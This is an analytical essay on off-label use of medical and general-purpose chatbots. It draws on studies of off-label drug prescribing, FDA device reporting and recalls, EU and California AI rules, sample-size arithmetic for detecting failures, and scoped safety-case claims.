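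*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec to find out whether off-label use does more harm than on-label use. The patients' electronic records included the reason for each of 151,305 new prescriptions and any adverse event. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence, according to the HMP Global Learning Network.

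| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk compared with on-label use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

Before adjustment, the difference between off-label and on-label use is about one extra adverse event for every 1,400 months of treatment. Differences between the patients may explain some of this. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, the commentator Dreischulte suggests that people treated off-label are likely to be more vulnerable already, which may be why the original trials excluded them. The researchers adjusted for patient differences, but no such adjustment is complete. The study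 also counted harms but not benefits, so it can't show how many off-label prescriptions were mistakes.

In the last row of the table, off-label use with strong evidence was about as safe as on-label use, although the interval includes a risk 38% higher. The evidence behind a use seems to matter more than whether the use is on the label. If the same holds for chatbots, developers should worry more about how many people use them in untested ways than about how many use them outside their intended use.

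Long experience with an untested use doesn't necessarily reveal its dangers. Kadiyala and colleagues recall that doctors prescribed hormone replacement therapy, approved for symptoms of menopause, to prevent heart disease. Observational studies had suggested it would work, but a randomized trial found that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer. Doctors also gave older people low-dose aspirin to prevent a first heart attack, until a trial found more major bleeding and no net benefit. In both cases, doctors had a plausible theory and years of practice, but didn't learn of the harm until a trial. A chatbot developer that sees few complaints about medical advice is in a weaker position than those doctors, because it seldom learns what happened to its users.

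### Counting off-label use of chatbots

Radley and colleagues could calculate an off-label rate because each drug had a list of approved uses and each prescription came with a diagnosis. A general chatbot has no list of approved uses, so published usage figures tend to count topics or signs of distress, with a language model or other software doing the sorting. Examples include Microsoft's count of Copilot conversations about someone else's symptoms and OpenAI's estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

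Neither figure is an off-label rate. A parent who asks what to bring to a vaccination appointment is having a health conversation that no disclaimer excludes, and a person with signs of mania may be asking for help with a business plan. To measure the rate, researchers would have to define the product's intended use, classify a sample of conversations against that definition, and correct for the classifier's errors. As with prescriptions, strict and loose definitions could give very different rates.

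Product names and descriptions provide cruder evidence. OpenAI lets anyone customize ChatGPT with their own instructions and publish the result in its GPT store as a custom GPT. *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) found 1,055 health-related GPTs in the store in September 2024. Of these, 927 were for patients or for both patients and professionals, and 624 (59%) had a professional title such as "doctor", "nurse" or "therapist" in their name or description. None appeared on the lists of approved AI devices in the US, EU or Australia.

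Chu and colleagues found their sample by searching for words that included "doctor", "nurse" and "therapist", so GPTs with those titles are overrepresented and the 59% doesn't describe health GPTs in general. They read the GPTs' names and descriptions, not people's conversations with them, and they don't suggest that all 1,055 needed approval. A GPT that explains medical terms to students may be harmless whatever its name.

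Use was also very concentrated. The 1,055 GPTs had been used in more than 360,000 conversations, but the ten most popular accounted for over 80% of them, and one alone for about 55%. That one was called "Therapist • Psychologist (non-medical therapy)", a name that claims two professions but disclaims medical treatment. Reviewers with limited time could therefore cover most of the use by checking ten GPTs. However, the figures are more than two years old, and the store may look quite different now.

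The creator of a GPT called "AI Cardiologist" has given the model a new label. Someone who asks it about chest pain is using the GPT as its creator describes it, even if the model's developer never intended the model for that use. A developer that counted only off-label use by its direct customers could therefore miss a good deal of medical use in products that others have built.

Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, examined one such product, a blood pressure app with an estimated 5 million downloads, whose "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4. The app opened with a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice, then offered users a choice of cartoon specialists. A tester told the "internist" about chest pain, nausea and shortness of breath after a long flight. These can be signs of a blood clot in the lung,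 but the app suggested jet lag and recommended sleep and light exercise. The paper reports only three test conversations, chosen to illustrate the risks, so it gives no error rate, but it does show that a disclaimer can have no visible effect on an app's behavior.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

A trained person stands between a prescription drug and the patient. A parent can't get trazodone for a child without persuading a doctor, but can get a chatbot's opinion immediately. This is probably the most important difference, although prescribers don't screen very well for evidence, since most of the off-label use that Radley and colleagues counted had little support. Doctors also protect patients by examining them and following up, and they can lose their licenses. When a doctor uses the chatbot, many of these protections remain, so the comparison with off-label prescribing is much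 closer.

Some safety evidence for drugs also carries over from one use to another. Kim points out that clinical trials establish safe doses, which partly limits the danger when a doctor prescribes the drug for something new. Similarly, doctors use a certain type of catheter, a thin tube that runs through a vein, in many unapproved ways, and they can judge from its width and flow rate whether it will suit a new site. Nobody can determine a language model's limits in this way, and testing its advice on sore throats doesn't show that its advice on chest pain is safe.

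Prescription records and chatbot transcripts have different gaps. A prescription record shows the drug, the dose and the date, but often not the reason. US doctors generally don't have to document the reason, whereas doctors in Quebec do, which is why Eguale and colleagues could do their study there (The Hospitalist's *An arena of the unknown* describes the arrangement). A chatbot transcript usually contains the reason, in the user's own words, but no outcome. A developer could therefore measure off-label use better than most health systems can, yet know less about its consequences. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic and list the inability to track off-label use among the obstacles to surveillance. That is certainly true for regulators and other outsiders, who can't see the transcripts.

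Drugs have far fewer possible uses than general-purpose AI models. The database behind Blankart and Lichtenberg's study pairs 2,375 drugs with 9,872 approved uses, or about four per drug. Off-label uses can also be listed. *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines* looked up 486 important drugs in a standard reference work and found documented off-label uses for 292 of them. A researcher can then check which of the listed uses have good evidence. For a general chatbot, the best available substitute is a list of the most common uses, which leaves out rare uses, some of which may be the most dangerous.

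The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, has more control over how its product is used than a drug company does. A manufacturer can't stop a doctor from prescribing trazodone for insomnia, but a developer can make its model refuse a request, add a warning or send the user to a crisis line. This control is easy to overuse. If drug companies had blocked every off-label prescription, many children and cancer patients would have gone without treatment, and a chatbot that refuses every health question outside its listed uses might leave some parents with nobody to ask at night.

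The developer's power to block a use also depends on noticing it. The "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4 even though GPT-4 was a hosted model. When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer has almost no control after release. Ong and colleagues note that third parties can freely modify and retrain such models. Users can remove the safeguards, the developer receives no transcripts, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies already downloaded. A safety claim for downloadable weights can't rely on blocking uses later, so it needs stronger evidence about off-label use before release.

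### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act addresses predictable off-label use more directly. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that doesn't accord with a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both the intended use and such misuse, and their instructions must include warnings about known or foreseeable dangers. "Misuse" is a harsh word for some of what this covers, such as a worried parent asking the sore-throat chatbot about a toddler.

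Under the US rule, known off-label use can count as evidence that the maker intends that use, which may turn the product into a medical device or put the maker in breach of its approval. If it doesn't count, the maker can largely disregard it when describing what its product is for. The EU approach avoids this choice because the use can remain outside the intended purpose while the maker still has to deal with the risk.

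Testing foreseeable off-label use can change a safety claim substantially. The sore-throat chatbot made dangerous mistakes in 1% of conversations within its label, but one in five conversations fell outside it. If all of those contained dangerous mistakes, the overall rate could have been as high as 20.8%. If the maker accepts that these conversations are foreseeable, tests them, and finds dangerous mistakes in 3%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3%, or 1.4%. The safety claim then covers off-label use as well, even though the label hasn't changed.

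Including foreseeable misuse removes some of the benefit of scoping, because the developer must also test the predictable exceptions to the intended use. There may be a dozen for the sore-throat chatbot, but the developer of a general assistant can foresee thousands from its usage data. It would have to choose which to test by how common they are and how much harm they could do. The Act's duty applies to high-risk systems, so it may not cover a general chatbot whose provider has kept it out of that category.

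### Davis's proposal for disclosure

Davis proposes a similar duty in US device law. The FDA would create a separate approval process for devices that use AI, which would require makers to consider foreseeable off-label uses, their dangers and any tests of them. The results would go into the user manual for hospitals and doctors. Davis wants a binding rule instead of more guidance, with a review perhaps every five years because the technology changes quickly. The FDA can't tell doctors how to use a device, so state medical boards would require doctors who rely on AI to be trained in it.

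The legal argument draws on *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 decision of Washington State's highest court. The manufacturer of a surgical robot had warned in its manual against using the robot to remove an obese patient's prostate. A surgeon did so anyway, and the patient suffered serious complications and died four years later. The court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Davis infers a general duty to warn about foreseeable off-label uses. This goes further than the case, since the manufacturer had already identified the danger and the dispute was about whom it had to tell. Davis acknowledges that the court didn't call the operation off-label.

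Davis expects manufacturers to object that approval already takes too long, and replies that the FDA shouldn't trade patient safety for speed and that warnings would reduce manufacturers' own liability. This reply is only partly convincing, because delay can harm patients too. In a passage Kim quotes, the FDA itself counts a patient's inability to get a potentially life-saving treatment as a safety concern.

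A more serious objection is that the proposal relies on a professional who reads the warnings. Hospital staff can act on a warning about a surgical robot or a program that examines X-rays, but a parent won't read a list of foreseeable off-label uses before asking an AI model about a sore throat. A consumer company would also have a reason to identify as few of these uses as possible, because under the US rule on intent, a candid list could become evidence of what the company intends.

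### Kim's proposals for stricter review

Kim thinks the problem starts with how AI devices reach the market. Of the 1,247 that the FDA had authorized, 96% came through the 510(k) pathway, which relies on substantial equivalence to an older device and often doesn't require a clinical trial. Kim would require a new AI device to perform at least as well as the older one on recent data that the new device wasn't trained on. The case for this is strong, because in a 2022 review that Kim cites, 70 of 86 AI systems for radiology were less accurate on outside data than on their developers' own.

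Kim also wants Congress to let the FDA refuse to clear a device because of what it can do beyond its stated use. This power would address off-label use directly, but almost any device built on a language model can do things beyond its stated use. If the FDA applied the power strictly, it would have to reject most of these devices, including useful ones. UpDoc's app might pass because a fixed algorithm sets the insulin dose, but the FDA would still have to decide how much it matters that the language model could also talk about chest pain.

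A bolder option is to regulate medical AI like drugs. Kim argues that doctors can judge a catheter from its shape but have to learn a drug's effects from trials, and that AI resembles the drug. Kim also lists practical objections: the FDA's drug center would need expertise it doesn't have, many products would have to count as drug-device combinations, and requiring a new application for every version of a model would be hard to reconcile with frequent software updates.

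Drug trials test the uses that a company wants on the label, and Radley and colleagues found that even after decades of such trials, most off-label use had little supporting evidence. Kim suggests that off-label drugs do less harm than expected because trials are the right way to evaluate drugs. Eguale and colleagues' results fit that view only for off-label uses that someone had tested. Regulating chatbots like drugs would probably improve the evidence for their labeled uses but not for unlisted ones, such as the parent's question.

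Kim's preferred long-term solution is a new FDA center for medical AI, which could keep test data and develop standards for products that increasingly do practitioners' work. Staffing is the obvious obstacle, since the agency had large job cuts in 2025. A center could at least test common off-label uses, which neither doctors nor manufacturers have had much reason to pay for. But its authority would presumably cover only medical products, and a general chatbot with a disclaimer might not qualify as one.

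## Postmarket surveillance and what it can detect

If people use a chatbot in ways its label doesn't cover, a safety claim limited to the label depends on someone noticing the resulting harm and correcting the product. Postmarket surveillance does this for drugs and medical devices in a series of steps, and a failure leads to a fix only if it gets through every step.

### From a failure to a fix

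Suppose a parent describes a six-year-old's sore throat to a chatbot, which replies that it is probably a virus and recommends rest. The child has an abscess beside the tonsil and is in the hospital two days later. The table compares what happens after this case with what happens after an insulin pump fails on a hospital ward.

| Step | Insulin pump in a hospital | Chatbot at home |
|---|---|---|
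| A failure occurs | The pump delivers too much insulin | The chatbot mistakes an abscess for a virus |
| Someone recognizes it | Nurses see the patient's blood sugar fall | The parent may think the illness simply got worse |
| Someone reports it | The hospital has a legal duty to report serious events | The parent has no such duty and may not know whom to tell |
| Someone computes a rate | The hospital knows roughly how many patients used the pump | The maker can count conversations, but not children with an abscess |
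| Someone assigns a cause | Engineers examine the pump | The model may have changed since, and may answer differently when asked again |
| The maker changes the product | It repairs or recalls the pumps | It can update the model for everyone at once, but may introduce new mistakes |

The parent may never learn that the advice was wrong. A needless warning is even harder to recognize, because a parent who spends the night in an emergency department over a cold will probably think the visit was a sensible precaution.

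Losses at each step multiply. If the chatbot makes 1,000 serious mistakes, parents recognize a fifth of them, and one in ten of those parents sends a report, the maker receives 20 reports. If a news story then makes parents twice as likely to report, the maker receives 40, although the chatbot is no worse than before. A rise in reports is therefore weak evidence that failures have increased, and an absence of reports is even weaker evidence that a product is safe.

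Even a complete count of failures means little without the exposure, which is the number of uses in which the failure could have occurred. Missing twenty abscesses would be terrible if 25 children had one, but fairly good if 2,000 did. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) analyzes 8,617 reports to the FDA about catheters that remove blood clots. The reports don't include the number of procedures, so the paper estimates events per year of reporting. This lets it rank the types of complication but not estimate a patient's risk of having one.

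Assigning a cause is especially hard when software writes text that people reuse. Ong and colleagues give the example of a program that drafts clinical notes. If the program invents a detail and nobody removes it, later notes may repeat the detail until nobody can tell where it came from.

### What the FDA's device reports capture

The FDA's main source of reports is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, while patients and clinicians may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the database works for AI, linking 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

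Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and an app-based blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories hold 82%. They warn against concluding that the top two products are unsafe. Nobody knows how often people used these products, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

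None of the reports gives the location of the event, 32% have no date, and 73% don't indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. The glucose monitor is the closest of these products to a chatbot, since its maker sells it directly to consumers. One user refused to troubleshoot the device with the company, and another never replied to the company's messages. Both reports in the "death" category concerned users of this monitor, but neither caller blamed the device.

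The form also fits many AI failures poorly because it sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A program that works less well for a group missing from its training data may be running as designed, so a doctor might not consider the problem a malfunction. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. About a quarter described an event potentially related to AI, and another 35% contained too little information to tell.

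Recalls provide a rough check on how much the reports miss. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. They searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. Of the 43 recalled devices, 14 had a report in MAUDE, seven appeared only in the European notices, and 22 appeared in neither.

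Companies may have found the fault in some of these 22 cases through their own testing, so surveillance did not necessarily fail in all of them. The researchers also matched records by product and maker names, which could miss some reports, and they don't show which reports came before a recall. But a regulator that relied on MAUDE alone would have had no report on two-thirds of the recalled devices. The median time from authorization to recall was about 15 months.

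The most common type of problem, found in 12 of the 43 recalled devices, involved how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Ren and colleagues estimate that devices with such a problem had about 3.3 times the risk of recall, although the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.7. If doctors and hospitals depart from expected use often enough to cause recalls, a label on a consumer chatbot is unlikely to prevent the same problem.

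### Looking for failures instead of waiting for reports

A chatbot's maker can have experts read a random sample of conversations. This skips the two weakest steps, which are the user noticing a mistake and reporting it. A pediatrician reading the parent's conversation might see that the chatbot never asked whether the child could open their mouth or swallow. The pediatrician still wouldn't know that the child had an abscess, so this review detects bad advice better than it detects harm.

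Repeating a benchmark is much cheaper. The maker asks the same questions every week and compares the scores. A large drop suggests that the model or the software around it has changed. A company that builds on someone else's model could discover an unannounced update this way within a day. But a fixed set of questions can't show changes in what users ask, such as more parents asking about toddlers. According to Mondaq's *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*, the FDA noted in 2025 that static benchmarks aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in real settings.

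The most informative method is to track what happens to patients. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* (2019) used machine learning to find details of implants in surgeons' reports, and proposed running such software continuously to monitor devices in near real time. Health records cover many kinds of patient over long periods, and they don't depend on anyone filing a complaint. But the method needs a record that connects the product to the patient. A surgeon writes down which implant a patient received, whereas a child's hospital record will rarely mention that a parent asked a chatbot for advice two days earlier.

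A chatbot could ask parents for permission to follow up a few days later and find out how the child is doing. This would provide some data on outcomes, although parents with a child in the hospital might be the least likely to reply. A maker would do better to compare the answers with medical records for a smaller group of families who agree.

### How many conversations it takes to notice a change

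Reading a random sample works only if the sample is large enough. Suppose serious failures normally occur in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and an update doubles the rate to 2. If experts review 100,000 random conversations, they can expect 10 failures at the old rate and 20 at the new one. The actual count will vary by chance. When the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly k failures:

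probability of k failures = (λᵏ × e^−λ) / k!

The maker has to choose how many failures will trigger an alarm. With the threshold at 16, the review catches the doubling about 84% of the time. If nothing has changed, it still gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. This table gives the number of reviews needed to do about as well in other situations.

| Change in serious failures | Random conversations to review |
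|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 100,000 |
| From 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 | About 350,000 |
| From 1 to 2 per 100,000 | 1 million |
| From 1 to 2 per million | 10 million |
| From 1 to 2 per 10,000, in a subgroup with 1% of conversations | 10 million |

Reading 100,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 5,000 hours. In the study of the mental health chatbot Ash, clinicians read 600 conversations. If a type of failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of that size would contain 0.06 such failures on average.

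The last row of the table matters most for off-label use. If 1% of conversations with the sore-throat chatbot concern toddlers, whom its label excludes, and the failure rate doubles only for them, the overall rate rises from 1 to 1.01 per 10,000. A review of 100,000 conversations would then raise an alarm 5.2% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had changed. The same review would, however, catch a disaster such as a failure rate of 100 per 10,000 for toddlers, which would roughly double the overall rate.

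Software could pick out the conversations about toddlers, so that experts read 100,000 conversations instead of 10 million. But if the chatbot has a million conversations a month, collecting those 100,000 will take ten months. This filtering also works only if the maker thinks to look for toddlers, and surveillance is most needed for the off-label uses that nobody has thought of.

The 84% figure is optimistic because it assumes that the maker knows the old rate exactly and that reviewers make no mistakes. If the maker has to estimate the old rate from another 100,000 conversations, the chance of catching the doubling falls to roughly 50%. If reviewers wrongly classified one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a serious failure, they would count about 110 failures before the change and 120 after it, and would catch the doubling only about one time in four.

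Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. A maker that reviewed a new sample every month, with an alarm at 16, would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold to 21 would cut that to 2%, but the review would then catch the doubling only 44% of the time in the first month and 83% within three months. At a million conversations a day, the doubled rate causes 100 extra serious failures a day, or about 9,000 over a three-month delay.

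A classifier can reduce both the work and the delay. Suppose one screens a million conversations, catches 80% of serious failures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Experts would read about 10,000 flagged conversations and find about 80 failures at the old rate or 160 at the new one, a difference that chance would almost never produce. This uses expert time far better than reading 100,000 conversations at random, as long as the classifier recognizes the failure.

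### Accepting more uncertainty before release

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device's benefits and risks before release in return for stronger monitoring afterward. The monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, periodic clinician review of samples, and checks for declining performance, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also asks how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies should divide the work.

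The case for this trade is that testing before release can't practically settle some questions. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 tests without a serious failure to show that such failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and those tests would have to resemble future conversations. Real users supply the right mix of questions automatically. The product may also change after release, for example when another company updates the underlying model, so even excellent prerelease testing can go out of date. Testing before release also delays access for people who could benefit from the device.

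The main objection is that the maker learns about the problem through harm to early users. If the rate of serious failure is 1 in 1,000 and a million people use the product on its first day, about 1,000 of them will experience a serious failure before anyone has finished reading a sample. Clinical trial participants also risk harm, but they know they are in a trial. The FDA made a similar point in 2021, when it declined to rely on remedies after release to deal with risky unlabeled uses.

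A gradual release would answer part of this objection. If the maker allowed only 10,000 conversations at first and had experts check all of them, it could expect about 10 serious failures at that rate and would almost certainly see at least one. The trade is much easier to defend if the maker adds users only as it gathers more evidence. But the maker would have to grow more slowly, and the most common failures would still reach some users.

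Lenz notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to use this option. It is trying something similar in a pilot program called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the program can collect data from real use without first getting the usual authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

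Lenz thinks the ideas for control after release may require new legal powers, a question the FDA left open. Under current law, the FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device on the market only in certain cases, such as when a failure would probably have serious health consequences or when many children use the device. The sore-throat chatbot might qualify if it were a regulated device. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could take months or years.

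Stakeholders disagree about who should monitor AI devices in use. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the devices' performance, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring, and device companies wanted the agency to keep to its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the outlet in 2026 that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening".

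General-purpose chatbots already reach the public without FDA review and with their safety still uncertain. Monitoring after release is supposed to make up for that uncertainty, but it is not yet clear whether anyone will require it.

### The UK workshop on surveillance

The AI Airlock program held another workshop in February 2026, on surveillance and software updates. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* again records the delegates' views, not the regulator's policy. The delegates considered a language model that summarizes patient records for the National Health Service, a tool that helps pharmacies assess possible skin cancers, and a research tool for inherited eye diseases.

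Delegates thought that surveillance should be able to detect use outside a product's intended purpose, and that makers should design the surveillance before release instead of adding it after something goes wrong. An overall score isn't enough for the skin cancer tool. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the tool could perform worse for people with darker skin while its average accuracy still looked good. Even with perfect reporting, a reliable failure rate for the eye disease tool would take time to establish, because each clinic sees few patients and the genetic tests that would confirm the tool's suggestions can take a long time.

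As with TORTUS's drafts, the worry with the record summarizer was that clinicians would check its output less carefully as they came to trust it. A hospital could track review times and corrections, but a drop in either might also mean that the summaries had improved. Another language model could grade the summaries, but it might miss the same errors the first model missed. The hospital could test both the clinicians and the grading model by inserting known errors into a small number of summaries in a safe setting and counting how many each catches.

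Benchmarks become less useful as a product takes on new patients and functions. But when the maker updates a benchmark, the new scores are no longer directly comparable with the old ones. Running both versions of the benchmark for a while would help. Delegates also worried that a series of small updates, each too minor to need a new assessment, could together produce a substantially different product.

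Someone also has to be able to act on what surveillance finds. Delegates wanted makers to specify in advance when they would return to an earlier version, but doubted that a hospital could easily go back to working without AI once it had reorganized its staff and routines around the software. That doubt weakens the case for releasing a product early on the promise of withdrawing it if monitoring finds a problem.

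### Paragon's proposal to target monitoring

Intensive monitoring of every AI device would be expensive, and some devices hardly need it. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes concentrating on devices that have both unpredictable outputs and a medium to high risk of harm. Outputs are unpredictable in this sense if the same input can produce different ones, either immediately or after the system has changed. Other devices would stay under the existing safety rules.

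One proposal for monitoring unpredictable medical devices divides them into two groups. If a device is unpredictable because it adapts to new data, the manufacturer's original tests would be repeated at intervals, which would grow longer if the results stayed stable. If the unpredictability is built into the model, as with many language models, hospitals would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining performance from their records. Hospitals that use the same device would pool summary results in a shared registry without exchanging patients' records.

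The registry would help detect rare failures sooner. A hospital that uses a device 5,000 times a year would need 20 years to accumulate the 100,000 uses in the detection example, while 40 such hospitals together would need six months. Comparing hospitals could also show that a problem comes from local training or patients rather than the software.

Coleman and Pencina model their proposal on Sentinel, a network the FDA launched in 2008 to search insurance claims and health records for safety problems while leaving the data with their owners. Sentinel has found bleeding risks from anticoagulants and heart failure risks from some diabetes drugs, though they acknowledge that it has also had failures. They want the FDA to set the goals and leave the work to coalitions of hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies, because the agency lacks the staff to do it. Participation would be voluntary,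 and they expect fear of lawsuits to encourage it.

Targeting surveillance by risk is sensible, but unpredictability is an incomplete measure of risk, because a chatbot could predictably give every parent of a toddler the same wrong answer. Coleman and Pencina partly allow for this by also considering whether the training data represents the patients and whether users' questions are ambiguous. Repeating the original tests takes little effort and can show whether the device has changed, but it won't detect changes in its users. The proposal also depends on hospitals and their records, so it would do little for a parent using a chatbot at home.

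### Monitoring and incident duties for AI makers

Laws written for AI fill only some of these gaps. The EU's AI Act has the broadest monitoring duty. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to assess risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must also report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, generally within 15 days, or 10 for a death. These postponed duties apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in certain regulated products.

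The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act, including incident reporting. Developers that sign it agree to monitor their models after release for large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. They also agree to report a broader range of incidents, including a single death or serious harm to one person's physical or mental health, even if the model contributed only indirectly. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm.

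California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on extreme events. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving a biological weapon.

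| Rule | Does it cover ordinary harm from off-label use? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, including through routine monitoring, but only if the system is high-risk |
| EU code of practice | Only if the harm is serious and the developer learns of the model's role |
| California's SB 53 | Almost never |

If the child with the abscess died after a parent relied on a general chatbot, the EU code could require a report, even if the chatbot's label excluded that use. But the reporting deadline starts only when the developer learns of the model's involvement, which the parent may not have recognized. If the child recovered after an unnecessary operation, the developer would have to decide whether the harm was serious enough to report. SB 53 wouldn't apply in either case, or even if the same mistake harmed 1,000 children in separate conversations. It is a reasonable law for rare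 disasters, but a safety claim about everyday advice can't rely on it for surveillance.

### Downloaded weights and private conversations

All of these duties are harder to carry out when people run a model on their own computers. Without transcripts, the developer doesn't know how much the model is used, because one download might lead to no conversations or to ten million. If a user reports a failure, the developer may not be able to tell whether the original model or a modified version caused it.

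Downloaded weights make surveillance easier in one way, because they don't change unless someone replaces or retrains them. A hospital that runs them can therefore rule out a silent update by the supplier. If the hospital also keeps the conversations and knows what happened to its patients, it can monitor the model better than the original developer could. A safety claim for such a model could make monitoring by the company or hospital that runs it a condition of use, but nobody could enforce that condition on a parent who runs the model on a laptop.

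Privacy protections leave gaps in monitoring even for hosted models. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the developer from keeping their conversations, and individual users can delete theirs. These protections are valuable, but the missing conversations may differ from the rest. Suppose reviewers can't see 10% of conversations, and serious failures occur in 10 per 10,000 of those but only 1 per 10,000 of the rest. A perfect review of the available conversations would find a rate of 1 per 10,000, while the true overall rate would be 1.9 per 10,000.

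A developer can reduce the gap without reading everyone's messages by asking some users for permission to review their conversations, or by running a classifier that keeps only counts. Counts can show that questions about toddlers have doubled, but an expert usually has to read some of the answers to tell whether they were dangerous. If mostly people with embarrassing or frightening symptoms refuse permission, reading more conversations from everyone else won't correct the estimate.

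## Safety cases limited to a stated use

When a developer can't test a use and surveillance may not catch its failures, the developer can leave that use out of the safety claim. For example, a developer could claim that a chatbot's advice about sore throats is acceptably safe for children aged 5 to 15, and the claim could be true even if the same chatbot gave dangerous advice about toddlers. The value of such a claim depends on whether and how the rest of the safety case addresses the risk to toddlers.

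### Conditions and envelopes

Lee and colleagues describe two ways to limit a claim in their January 2026 paper on constructing safety cases. A constrained claim holds that a system is safe under listed conditions. In their example, a system is safe when it takes only text from internal sources and only authorized employees use it. If an outsider gets in and the system does harm, the claim is still true, because its conditions didn't hold. Lee and colleagues therefore expect a developer who makes such a claim to show that something enforces those conditions, which for this system might be a login.

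In an envelope-constrained claim, the developer claims that the system is safe within limits that testers have validated, and that it detects when it has left those limits and moves to a safe state. In the paper's example, the system might stop, offer a reduced service or hand over to a person.

The sore-throat chatbot could have either kind of claim:

- **Constrained:** The advice is acceptably safe when a parent asks about a child aged 5 to 15.
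- **Envelope-constrained:** The advice is acceptably safe for those children. The chatbot asks the child's age before advising, and it refers parents of younger children to a nurse.

If the parent of a two-year-old gets advice without being asked the child's age, that conversation disproves the envelope-constrained claim but not the constrained claim. The envelope-constrained claim is riskier for the developer to make and more useful to everyone else, because evidence from outside the scope can prove it wrong.

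Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. Conditional claims backed by test results were the most common form, but no more than 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in operation. Researchers have evidently put much more work into stating conditions than into checking whether those conditions hold.

### The operational design domain of a self-driving car

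Engineers call the conditions in which a self-driving car is designed to drive itself its operational design domain. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that a system's danger depends on its surroundings, and that engineers have little interest in contrived scenarios they never designed it for. Engineers also usually limit the safety case to harm from intended use and leave out attackers.

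A driverless taxi can enforce much of its domain without relying on the passenger.

| | Driverless taxi | Sore-throat chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Mapped streets in one city | Children aged 5 to 15 |
| How the system checks it | Satellite positioning, sensors and a map | It asks the parent |
| What it does outside the limit | Refuses the destination, or pulls over | Declines to advise and suggests a nurse |
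| What can still go wrong | The sensors miss a flooded road, or the taxi stops somewhere dangerous | The parent gives the wrong age, or can't reach a nurse |

The taxi measures its location, whereas the chatbot relies on what someone types. Their fallbacks also differ, because stopping safely ends the danger from the taxi's driving, but giving a parent no answer leaves a sick child as ill as before.

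A monitor can track how well a system performs as well as what it is working on. Habli and colleagues describe aircraft software that switches from an AI component to a conventional one if the AI's performance drops too far. They add that monitoring performance is difficult for an image classifier, because during use nobody supplies the right answer to compare with its output. A chatbot has the same problem. A filter may recognize that a question is about a toddler, but recognizing a wrong answer about a ten-year-old takes roughly the medical knowledge that the chatbot lacked.

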